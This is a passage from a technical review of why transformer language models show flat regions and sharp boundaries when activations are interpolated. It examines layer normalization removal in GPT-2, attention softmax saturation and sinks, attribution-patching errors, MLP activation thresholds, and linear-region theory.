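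Late layers tolerated more noise than early ones mostly because their activations were larger. They tolerated 14.7 times as much noise after 10,000 training steps and 7.1 times as much after 36,000, but the typical size of a coordinate also grew about eightfold with depth, from roughly 0.13 to 1.0. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled every layer's activations to the same size and retrained the classifiers, late layers tolerated only 1.8 to 3.1 times as much noise as early ones, and at 8 of the 37 points in training, noise tolerance no longer rose consistently with depth.

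The same correction removed an apparent decline in noise tolerance over training. The average noise level the classifiers tolerated fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but after rescaling it rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. Late and early layers still differ by a factor of about two, but Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that this difference is real robustness, because layers also differ in how their activations spread over the available directions.

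The classifiers worked on the same layer that received the noise, so no later layer could suppress it. The experiment therefore does not measure flat regions, where a network's output fails to respond to a change. It does expose a mistake that any study of flat regions could make, which is to push activations at several layers by the same absolute distance. Measuring the push as an angle or as a fraction of the way from A to B avoids this mistake, and most of the interpolation experiments do one or the other. Differences in length can also affect the readout. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked for this by measuring cosine distance, which ignores length, instead of L² distance, and their results held.

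### Taking the division out

The arithmetic makes normalization an unlikely cause of flat regions, but it treats one normalization at a time. A trained model could combine 73 of them in ways that a single Jacobian does not reveal. Baroni and colleagues built the models that allow a direct test. In all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the standard deviation σ, which depends on the input, with a fixed number σ̄:

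FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Dividing by a fixed number makes layer normalization a linear map plus a constant, so the division no longer introduces any nonlinearity. The fixed number is the average standard deviation over the tokens in the training data when the replacement is made, which keeps the new map close to the old one for typical activations.

Replacing all the normalizations at once broke the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They started with the inputs to the MLPs, layer by layer, then did the inputs that produce attention's queries and keys, then those that produce its values, and finally the normalization before the unembedding. Because they treated the two kinds of attention input separately, GPT-2 Large needed 109 replacements, four to six training steps apart. Its fine-tuning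 took 600 steps, or about 310 million tokens, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

An extra loss term kept training stable by penalizing differences in standard deviation between token positions, measured before the last normalization. If all positions have nearly the same standard deviation, dividing by a constant is nearly the same as dividing by each position's own value. An early version without this term worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

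Fine-tuning changes a model even if nobody removes anything, so Baroni and colleagues also trained a control for every size, with the same number of steps and the same learning rates but with normalization left in. The losses on held-out OpenWebText text were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Gap to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
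| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

All four models without normalization do better than the originals, but only because they had extra training on this kind of text, so the control is a fairer comparison. For GPT-2 Large, the gap of 0.014 from the control means the model without normalization gives the correct next token a probability about 1.4% lower (geometric mean). Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so normalization seems to contribute a little that the other components cannot fully replace.

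The GPT-2 models without normalization are overconfident, which affects measurements of flat regions. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Because of the final softmax, a more confident model has flatter KL curves, so a comparison with ordinary GPT-2 should use the logits.

They can also fail badly on unusual text. GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a broader collection of text, against 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 samples caused nearly all of this, and they contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that the fine-tuning text lacked. In an ordinary GPT-2, the last normalization limits how large the logits can get by fixing the length of the vector that goes into the unembedding (up to γ and β), but dividing by a fixed number removes that limit.

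The internal activations changed as well. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector for the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without normalization, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Because the model was retrained and its activations changed, a similar curve in both models does not prove that both produce it in the same way.

Baroni and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on curvature, although they were not looking for flat regions. Attribution patching is a shortcut for predicting how the output would change if an experimenter replaced one activation with another from a different prompt. It extrapolates in a straight line from the derivative of the output at the current activation, so the prediction is exact if the output changes linearly between the two activations and fails badly if the output stays flat and then jumps. Researchers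 had suspected layer normalization of causing much of the error.

On 480 prompts, removing normalization from GPT-2 Small did not improve the predictions. The improvement over the fine-tuned control averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. All the prompts had the same sentence structure, and extrapolation errors can take shapes other than a flat stretch followed by a jump. Still, between pairs of real activations, the output was about as nonlinear without the division as with it.

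### The same interpolation in both versions of GPT-2 Large

Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their interpolation in the version of GPT-2 Large without normalization. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token and interpolated between the two activations of that token early in the network. At each step they recorded the logits and computed the relative output distance from both endpoints. The curves are almost identical to those of the ordinary model, and the prompt pair that had two flat regions and a sharp boundary still has them.

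This shows that flat regions do not require normalization. Shinkle and Heimersheim had also removed the flat regions in the ordinary model by holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant, but that experiment could not rule out normalization because each of those blocks begins with its own. The modified model has no division by σ, and the logits come before the final softmax. The only remaining sources of nonlinearity are attention and the GELU units, so these and the learned weights around them are enough to produce flat regions.

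The evidence is a comparison by eye on example prompts. The boundary is slightly less sharp without normalization. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that removing the normalizations disrupted the model and that the fine-tuning may have been too short to restore the full sharpness, since boundaries sharpen during training. But the small loss could also mean that normalization had been sharpening the boundary a little. Running the interpolation in the fine-tuned control of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, because that model had the same number of training steps and kept its normalization.

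A finding by Shinkle and Heimersheim suggests that normalization does some sharpening in the ordinary model. They found that residual-stream activations get shorter near the boundary, even though they had corrected the length where they inserted the activation. The midpoint calculation may explain this. If an activation in a later layer is a mixture of the two endpoints' activations while it crosses the boundary, it will be shorter than either of them.

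They also computed the size of layer normalization's Jacobian and found that it rises at the same place. This follows from the drop in length. The Jacobian is 1/σ times a projection that keeps d − 2 directions, so its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is √(d − 2)/σ, which goes up when σ goes down. Each normalization therefore passes on changes more strongly near the boundary than inside the flat regions.

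The version without normalization cannot amplify short activations in this way, because its divisor stays at σ̄ however short the activation becomes. Its boundary is still nearly as sharp. Either the amplification adds little, or fine-tuning changed other parts of the network to compensate. Shinkle and Heimersheim leave both possibilities open and add that the MLPs' weights could have taken over the role. Fine-tuning used only a small fraction of the text in GPT-2's original training, so it seems unlikely that the network built flat regions from scratch. Adjusting existing weights to replace a mild amplification would have been a much smaller change.

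GPT-2 Large also did nearly all its learning with normalization in place, before fine-tuning removed it, so its weights may have acquired their flat regions partly because of normalization. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that a model trained without normalization from the beginning might have flat regions that involve no drop in length, or that arise by some other mechanism.

Baroni and colleagues mention small language models that Noa Nabeshima trained without normalization in 2024, and *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) cites several newer papers on transformers without it. There appears to be no published interpolation test on any of these models. One popular replacement for normalization, Dynamic Tanh, would complicate such a test. It applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate of the residual stream, where α is a scaling factor, and tanh levels off on both sides, so a flat region could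 come from the replacement itself. Nabeshima's models would be a cleaner test, but they are very small, and boundaries are less sharp in the smaller models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families.

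## The softmax in attention: heads that put nearly all weight on one token

In GPT-2 Large, the remaining candidates are attention and the GELU units. Attention is an obvious candidate because it uses softmax, the same function that saturated in the distilled classifiers. A transformer applies this softmax in every head of every layer, over the tokens of the prompt rather than over possible next tokens as in the final softmax.

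### How a head's output goes flat

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update the last token, it takes the dot product of that token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token so far, including the last token's own key. The score is

sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d

where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax turns the scores into weights wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ), and the head puts out the weighted sum of the values, u = Σ wⱼvⱼ.

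If the top score among S tokens exceeds each of the others by at least Δ, then each of the other S − 1 terms in the softmax's denominator is at most e^(−Δ) times the top one. The other tokens together therefore get at most (S − 1)e^(−Δ) of the weight. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) gives this bound and notes that the softmax's Jacobian, which has the same form as for the final softmax, shrinks as the bound does.

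With two tokens, the derivative of the first token's weight with respect to the gap between the scores is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6, which makes the head about a hundred times less sensitive. More tokens make saturation harder to reach. With 1,000 tokens, a top score 10 above the next highest still leaves up to 4.5% of the weight on the other 999 tokens, because their small weights add up. With two tokens, the same lead leaves less than 0.005%.

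If the values stay fixed and the scores change by small amounts dsⱼ, the head's output changes by

du = Σ wⱼ (vⱼ − u) dsⱼ

When one token has nearly all the weight, the head's output u is nearly equal to that token's value, so that token's term in the sum is close to zero. The other terms are small because their weights are tiny. Small changes in the attention scores therefore barely change the output, unless some of the values are very far apart.

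Attention can create flat regions this way even though its softmax compares tokens and never applies a threshold to a single coordinate of a token's vector. The head adds a whole vector to the residual stream, so if its weight jumps from one token to another, all the coordinates of that vector can jump at once.

### Straight lines, a parabola and a jump

Janiak and colleagues interpolate only the last token's activation. Earlier tokens cannot attend to it, so their keys and values stay the same in every layer, and only the last token's query, key and value change.

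Take the first attention block after the interpolation and set aside the normalization before the queries and keys. The last token's query then moves in a straight line as α, the fraction of the path covered, goes from 0 to 1. The key of an earlier token is fixed, which makes the score against that token a linear function of α. The last token's score against itself is quadratic, because its query and its key both move:

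s(α) = c₀ + c₁α + c₂α²

Now suppose that two earlier tokens compete for the weight and that the first leads at the start by the same gap by which it trails at the end. The head's output then moves between the two tokens' values as follows:

| Gap at the start and end | Weight on the first token at the start | Movement in the first 40% of the path | Movement in the middle fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
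| +2 to −2 | 88% | 37% | 26% |
| +8 to −8 | 99.97% | 17% | 66% |
| +20 to −20 | nearly 100% | 2% | 96% |

The last row shows a flat region, a sharp boundary and a second flat region, all from one head whose scores change at a steady rate. The output jumps where the scores cross, which may not be halfway along the path. For example, if the gap between the scores goes from +4 to −12, they cross a quarter of the way along. If the gap shrinks from 12 to 6, the scores never cross, and the output stays nearly constant over the whole path.

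Earlier tokens' scores are straight lines, and two straight lines cross at most once, so an earlier token that loses its lead to another earlier token cannot regain it further along the path. The last token's own score is a parabola, which can cross a line twice. For example, if it leads another token's score by 6.4 at both ends and trails by 3.6 in the middle, the last token's weight on itself falls from 99.8% to 3% and then recovers. The head's output would still change in the two outer stretches, because a head that puts all its weight on the moving token passes on that token's value, which changes linearly with α. Saturation therefore flattens the output only if the favoured token stays fixed.

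One head is also a small part of a model. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and if many of them switched at different points along the path, the sum of their outputs would rise in many small steps. Attention would produce one sharp boundary only if many heads switched at about the same point, or if later layers amplified a few of the switches. Constant head outputs would not be enough for a flat region either, because the change itself still travels along the direct path. Whether a model meets these requirements depends on its learned weights, which the softmax formula does not determine.

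### Important heads with almost no gradient

The best-known evidence that trained heads saturate comes from AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which sought a faster way to find the important parts of a language model. AtP* started from activation patching, in which an experimenter runs a model on one prompt but replaces the value of a single internal component with its value from another prompt. If the loss changes a lot, the component matters. This method is slow because every component needs its own run, and Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion MLP neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

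Attribution patching, the straight-line approximation that Baroni and colleagues also used, estimates all the effects from gradients, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating every head's query, key, value and output at every token position as a separate component. In one test, the original prompt named the city of Barcelona and the model had to supply the country, while the replacement values came from a prompt about Beijing and China.

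For this pair of prompts, they measured the true effect of each attention component in the 12-billion-parameter model and compared the ranking by true effect with the shortcut's ranking. The shortcut ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, the replacement changed the attention weights substantially.

Because of saturation, a gradient estimate can miss such a change. Suppose a token's score is 6 above that of its only competitor on the original prompt and would be 2 below it after the replacement. The token's weight would fall from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The gradient method multiplies the change in the gap, 8, by the derivative at the starting point, 0.0025, and predicts a drop of only 0.02, less than a fortieth of the actual drop.

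Kramár and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the softmax again. For each replaced query or key they worked out the new attention weights exactly, and used the gradient only for what comes after them:

estimated effect = Σ (new wⱼ − old wⱼ) · ∂L/∂wⱼ

where L is the loss and the sum runs over all the weights that the replacement changes. Doing this for every query and key costs less than two extra forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, it recovered many of the components that the shortcut had missed. A second correction, for positive and negative effects that happen to cancel, contributed less to the result for attention components.

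The new calculation differs from the old one only in how it handles the softmax, so the old one must have missed the effects at that step. An estimate that is far too small suggests that the head was already saturated on the original prompt. If the original scores had been in the steep part of the softmax and the new scores in the flat part, the gradient would have overestimated the effect.

Kramár and colleagues compared ranks and did not count saturated heads, so their experiment can't be used to estimate how common saturation is. The detailed comparison comes from one pair of short prompts. The corrected method also worked well in their other tests, which included a random pair and 120 variations of a sentence about people's names, but they warn that other kinds of prompts or models might behave differently. Each test replaced one query or key in a single step, with no intermediate points,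 so it could not detect a flat region or measure its width.

### Training sharpens the weights

A rough calculation for GPT-2 small suggests that training saturates the heads, rather than that they start out saturated. The initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and normalized inputs have 768 coordinates of typical size 1. Each coordinate of a query or key then has a standard deviation of about 0.55, and the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The lead of 6 in the two-token example is about 20 times the standard deviation of the scores. An untrained GPT-2 therefore spreads its attention almost evenly, although it has the same softmax as the trained model.

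The query and key matrices have to grow for the scores to move further apart. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores cannot exceed a limit proportional to each matrix's largest singular value, the most that matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying random weights by a large enough number would also saturate the heads, so saturation can occur without learning, but not at GPT-2's usual starting scale.

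Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, show why training might concentrate the weights even when the task does not require it. They studied a simplified head in which training adjusts the scores and values directly and all tokens start with equal weight. The output depends only on the weighted sum of the values, so many sets of weights could solve the task equally well.

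During training, each token's value changes in proportion to its attention weight, and its score rises if its value reduces the loss more than the weighted average does. A token with a slight early advantage therefore gains weight, so its value improves faster and its score rises further. Varre and colleagues prove that one token eventually gets all the weight under a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Under a squared loss, the gradients vanish sooner, so the weight concentrates only partially.

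The softmax is necessary for this feedback but not sufficient. Varre and colleagues attribute the effect to training the scores and values together. They did not see the same concentration when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention, which other researchers had trained with matched settings and computing power. On samples from The Pile, the softmax model's heads gave a much larger share of their weight to the top-scoring token. This comparison is important support for the argument because the proofs cover an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, but it includes only one pair of models.

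Yoshihara's experiment suggests that training can produce too much saturation. When the training method let the attention matrices in GPT-2 small grow freely, their largest singular values exploded and training became unstable. Versions that fixed these singular values trained normally. Yoshihara attributes the instability to saturation, which would leave almost no gradient to correct the queries and keys. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Yoshihara did not measure the scores or the attention weights.

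### Heads that rest on the first token

A high attention weight doesn't always mean that a head has found something relevant. Many heads put much of their weight on the first token of the prompt, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, goes to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and others of a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

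These averages do not imply that the heads are saturated. A head with 80% of its weight on one token and 20% on another has 64% of the maximum sensitivity. An average of 80% could come from many such heads, or from a mixture of fully saturated heads and others that hardly use the first token.

Part of the reason for sinks is built into the softmax. Its weights must add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports a small test of this explanation, in which a one-layer model had to act only at a trigger token. With softmax attention, the model put nearly all its weight on the first token at all other positions. With ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, it did about equally well with almost no weight on the first token.

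Which token serves as the sink, and how much weight it receives, depends on training. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's key vector has a small norm but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives the token a high attention score. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports adding a learnable sink to give unused weight an explicit place to go. The sink absorbed much of the unwanted attention in some heads, but other heads continued to use the first token.

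The size of the sink token's value vector also matters for flat regions. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. The marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds very little by default and much more after an apostrophe. A switch like this could create a boundary. But a head that attends to the marker throughout the interpolation adds the same small vector at every step, so it cannot bend the curve.

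Sinks may also make a model less sensitive by limiting how far a change in one token spreads to others. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and traced how far the change spread through the other tokens' activations. It spread much less with the beginning-of-text marker in place than without it. They attribute this to the marker taking attention weight that could otherwise go to the altered word. The comparison is imperfect because removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input. It also measures how a change passes between tokens, whereas the interpolation curves follow a change within the last token.

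### Longer prompts spread the weight

The bound (S − 1)e^(−Δ) implies that a head's lead, Δ, has to increase with the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep the leftover weight constant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also derives this requirement. The exact requirement depends on how many other tokens have scores close to the top one. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, use this dependence to explain why earlier analyses disagreed about how much to sharpen the softmax for long texts.

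Veličković and colleagues prove that a trained transformer cannot meet this requirement for arbitrarily long texts. If a head's scores differ by at most δ, none of the n tokens can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention weight. A model with fixed parameters and a finite vocabulary starts from a finite set of vectors, and its continuous layers keep all later activations within limits that do not depend on the length of the text. The difference between scores is therefore bounded, so every attention weight must approach zero as n grows.

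A single head that had learned to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16 illustrates the result. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 but fell to 53.8% with 1,024 items and 12.4% with 16,384. The spread between the highest and lowest scores is limited in pretrained models too. On a file of about 4,000 tokens of code, it averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B.

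With a spread of 5.69, a token can receive at most about 7% of the weight in a prompt of 4,000 tokens, but up to 97% in a prompt of ten. The spread varied a great deal between heads, and with the largest in Gemma 2B, 14.78, one token could receive over 99% even among 4,000. Saturation may thus be common in the short prompts that researchers use for patching and interpolation and much rarer in long documents. The low average is hard to reconcile with the strong sinks in other measurements, but those measurements used different models and texts, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that sinks tend to weaken as prompts get longer.

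The same effect appears in a model that retrieves documents. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the relevant document among 256, then tested it with up to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. As the number of documents grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Some heads still gave that document the highest score, but the weight was spread over too many other documents. The researchers raised the success rate on one benchmark from 0.2% to 20.0% by scaling up the scores with the number of documents and limiting how many took part in attention.

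Unlike a saturated head, a head that spreads its weight over many tokens can still change its output steadily as the query moves. Each token's score has little influence on its own, but moving the query changes all the scores together, and the small shifts can add up. If attention causes the flat regions in short prompts, adding irrelevant text before the same pair of endings should therefore soften the boundary, unless the top token's score leads the others by a very large margin in the heads involved.

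Attention can produce a flat region with a sharp edge, and trained models contain saturated heads that could contribute to one. This does not show that attention causes the flat regions researchers have observed. Kramár and colleagues replaced individual queries and keys, which does not test how a whole model responds along a path. Holding attention's outputs constant in GPT-2 Large left its flat regions largely intact.

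## ReLU and GELU thresholds: from one unit to the gates of Qwen2-0.5B

The MLP is the last of the four places in a transformer where small changes could have little or no effect. Each MLP unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually with a bias added, and applies ReLU, GELU or a similar function to the result, h.

### One unit has one flat side

GELU(h) is h·Φ(h), where Φ(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below h. Its slope is Φ(h) + h·φ(h), with φ the normal density. Swish, which many newer language models use, is h/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The slopes at a few inputs are:

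| Input h | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

At h = −3, a GELU unit passes on about 1% of a small change and a Swish unit about 9%, both with the sign reversed. How far an activation has to move to change h by a given amount depends on the unit's incoming weights, not on the GELU or Swish formula. If training makes those weights and the bias ten times larger, h runs from −3 to 3 over a tenth of the distance, and the bend looks ten times as sharp.

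On a path along which h rises steadily from −2 to 2, a ReLU unit puts out nothing for the first half and then climbs at a constant rate to the end. The curves for dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B are flat at both ends, so one such unit cannot produce them. Two units can:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 when z is below 0, equals z between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that. It is flat below 0 because both units are off, and flat above 1 because both are on with a slope of 1, so their slopes cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The ramp can be as steep as we like, since k·ReLU(z) − k·ReLU(z − 1/k) rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/k.

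The threshold is built in, but nearly everything else about this step is learned. Both units must respond to the same direction in activation space, their biases must put the thresholds at the two ends of the ramp, and their outgoing weights must be equal and opposite. If the second outgoing weight is 10% too small, the part above the ramp, which should be flat, has a slope of 0.1. Two units with random weights over the 896 coordinates of Qwen2-0.5B respond to nearly perpendicular directions, so a well-matched pair is very unlikely to arise by chance. With GELU in place of ReLU, the corners are rounded, and the slope is still about −0.01 at a distance of 3 beyond either end of the ramp.

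### Units with gates

*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers (2026)* calls gated linear units a popular choice in modern language models and gives PaLM, LLaMA and Gemma as examples. Qwen2 also uses them, in the version called SwiGLU. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊗ (Zx)

where W and Z are learned matrices and ⊗ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each unit thus computes two weighted sums of its input x, a gate g and a value v, and puts out Swish(g)·v. By the product rule, a small step along a path changes this output by

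Swish′(g)·v·dg + Swish(g)·dv

When the gate input g is −5, Swish(g) and its slope are both about −0.03, so the output hardly moves unless v is large. When g is large and positive, the output is close to g·v. Both factors change linearly along a straight path, so the output there follows a parabola. The parabola has no upper flat stretch, so a gated unit is flat on only one side, like a ReLU unit.

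The sign of a gate's input g does not determine whether the gate is open or closed. When g rises from −0.1 to 0.1, Swish(g) rises from about −0.05 to 0.05, and the unit's output passes smoothly through zero. At g = −1 the gate is negative but far from closed, since Swish(−1) is −0.27.

Language models may not need a threshold in the gate. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) cites work on bilinear MLPs, which multiply the two sums without Swish, and says they perform competitively. Units of this kind have no flat side, so interpolating in such a model would directly test whether flat regions require thresholds in the MLP.

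### Silence does not cancel anything

When every unit in the MLP is off, x + MLP(x) is just x plus a constant, so a change in x passes through at full size. The MLP can cancel a change only if some of its units are active.

Let t be the distance covered along a path of length 1, and suppose that the MLP adds an amount m(t) in the direction of the path. One way to get a sharp boundary in the sum is

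m(t) = −t + 5·ReLU(t − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(t − 0.6)

The sum t + m(t) is 0 up to t = 0.4, rises to 1 by t = 0.6 and stays there. Over the first 40% of the path, the two units with thresholds are off, so the sum is flat only because the term −t in m(t) cancels t. Producing that term requires at least one unit that stays active along the whole path.

A boundary can also appear without any cancellation:

m(t) = 100·ReLU(t − 0.4) − 100·ReLU(t − 0.6)

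Now the sum is 0.4 at t = 0.4, 20.6 at t = 0.6 and 21 at the end. The relative output distance is 2% before the jump and 98% after it, and the plotted curve would look almost the same as the previous one.

Cancellation maps two activations that were 0.4 apart inside the first flat region to the same output, so no later layer can separate them, whereas stretching leaves them 0.4 apart. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to compare the absolute distance between two points in the same flat region before and after the layers in question. Janiak and colleagues divide by the total distance, which removes this information.

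Descriptions of error correction can be ambiguous in the same way. Finlayson and colleagues describe real activations as lying in attracting basins, but they define compression relative to the surrounding regions. They also summarize earlier evidence of error correction as an expansion of the regions between tokens. Stretching at the boundary fits both descriptions, even if activations inside a basin don't move closer together.

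MLPs may not be nonlinear enough for either mechanism. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* discusses MLPs in which, by its criterion, 90% of the computations are nearly linear. It gives several reasons: GELU is close to a straight line over most of its range, small deviations average out across thousands of units, and an MLP whose output is small compared with the residual stream leaves the layer nearly linear whatever it computes. A nearly linear MLP could still cancel a change, because cancellation is a linear operation. But if it cancelled equally along the whole path, the output would shrink everywhere and the relative curve would stay straight. A boundary therefore needs some nonlinearity, which could build up from mild bends in many layers.

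### Linear regions are not flat regions

Researchers studied thresholds long before anyone plotted flat regions in language models, mostly by counting the pieces into which they divide a network's input space. In a ReLU network every unit is either on or off at a given input. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the full list of these states an activation pattern and prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region, often called a polytope. Inside a polytope nothing switches. The units that are off contribute zero, the others pass h on unchanged, and the whole network reduces to one affine map, Ax + b. (Two neighbouring patterns can happen to give the same map, in which case the linear region is larger than the polytope, but this is rare.)

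An affine map can have any slope. The network is equally linear in a polytope where it multiplies every change by 50 and in one where it multiplies every change by 0.01, but only the second is flat. A flat region can contain many polytopes if A is small in all of them, at least in the directions that matter.

Linear regions do set a minimum number of thresholds. Within one polytope the output moves along a straight line at constant speed. A curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again therefore has to pass through at least three polytopes and cross at least two of the walls between them. (Most papers call these walls boundaries, a word that already has another use here.)

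Crossing a single wall usually changes little. With one hidden layer, A is W₂DW₁, where D again holds the units' slopes, here 1 for on and 0 for off. Switching one unit on adds the product of its outgoing and incoming weights to A, one term in a sum that may have thousands. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue from this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that neighbouring polytopes transform their inputs in similar ways, as long as no unit has unusually large weights.

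None of this is exact for a real transformer, because GELU, Swish, the softmax in attention and normalization are not piecewise linear. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) called defining linear regions for smooth nonlinearities an open problem. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) derives bounds for an idealized transformer with ReLU units and attention that selects tokens outright. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each smooth nonlinearity with a small ReLU network accurate enough to preserve the model's predictions on a given dataset. Most experiments record the sign of h and treat a change of sign as a crossing.

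### How many thresholds there are, and where

A deep ReLU network can have exponentially many linear regions. For example, a network with only 3n + 4 units can compute a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that adding a little random noise to this network's weights destroys most of the teeth. The paper also proves that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

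Training changed the number of regions along a line very little. In fully connected networks that learned to classify MNIST digits with 95 to 98% accuracy, a line through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had units. This number dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. The distance from a typical input to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units.

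In their other paper, they tried to raise the count with tasks that should reward complexity. A network of 96 units had to memorize random labels for random points in a plane. It started with about 96²/2, or 4,608, regions, and training raised the number by no more than a small factor. If the number of thresholds is nearly the same before and after training, it can't explain why flat regions appear during training. Training must move the thresholds or alter how much each one changes the slope.

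Black and colleagues measured where units switch on or off in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. They took the activations of two images at a late layer, counted the units from there to the output whose on-off state differed, and divided by the distance between the activations. This ratio was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class, and the gap grew towards the output. An untrained network showed no such gap. The effect was statistically very clear but small, so most of the switches between two classes have little to do with the difference between them.

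They also scaled an activation up and down without changing its direction, predicting that the network's output class would change where walls were dense. The results only partly matched this prediction. Wall density peaked between the activation and the origin, but when they lengthened the activation, the class changed many times in stretches with few walls. The class can evidently change without an unusual number of walls nearby, because a different logit can become the largest within a single polytope.

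In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found a much larger shift by training for longer. They trained a ReLU network with four layers of 200 units on only 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. To measure how many thresholds lay near an image, they placed a small frame of points around it and counted the units whose sign differed between those points. The count fell at first, rose while the network fitted the training data, and began a final fall after roughly 10,000 steps. Exact maps of two-dimensional slices of the input space showed that the thresholds had gathered along the decision boundary, leaving large linear regions around the training images. The network's slope was also highest at the decision boundary.

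This doesn't really contradict Hanin and Rolnick. Walls can move without changing much in number, and a count along a whole line would miss the move. Their MNIST runs were also short. At their reported batch size of 128, 20 passes through the 60,000 training images take about 9,400 steps, just short of when the migration began in the other experiment. The training sets differed greatly in size, so this comparison is rough.

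Humayun and colleagues saw similar dynamics in networks with GELU units, including a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare. Batch normalization, which many standard image classifiers use, weakened the migration of thresholds away from the data. In a ResNet-18 trained with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, the number of thresholds near the data kept rising.

The clustered thresholds do not necessarily produce the sharp decision boundary. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) add small random shifts to the biases and show that the density of walls near an input is approximately a sum over units. Each unit contributes the size of its gradient, ‖∇h‖, times the chance that its threshold lies at that input (units with no active path to the output don't count). A unit deep in the network therefore produces many walls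 within a short distance wherever the earlier layers make its h change quickly.

Stretching or compression in early layers can thus cause differences in how many thresholds later units cross. If early layers stretch the space around a decision boundary, by whatever means, later units vary more there and cross more thresholds, while compression around the data leaves them barely moving and crossing few.

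Patel and Montúfar also prove that the density of walls limits how steep the function can be on average over the data. That would explain why a network with few thresholds near its training images is also flat there. But the limit is looser when later layers can strongly amplify changes, and Patel and Montúfar say it may not fully account for what happens during training.

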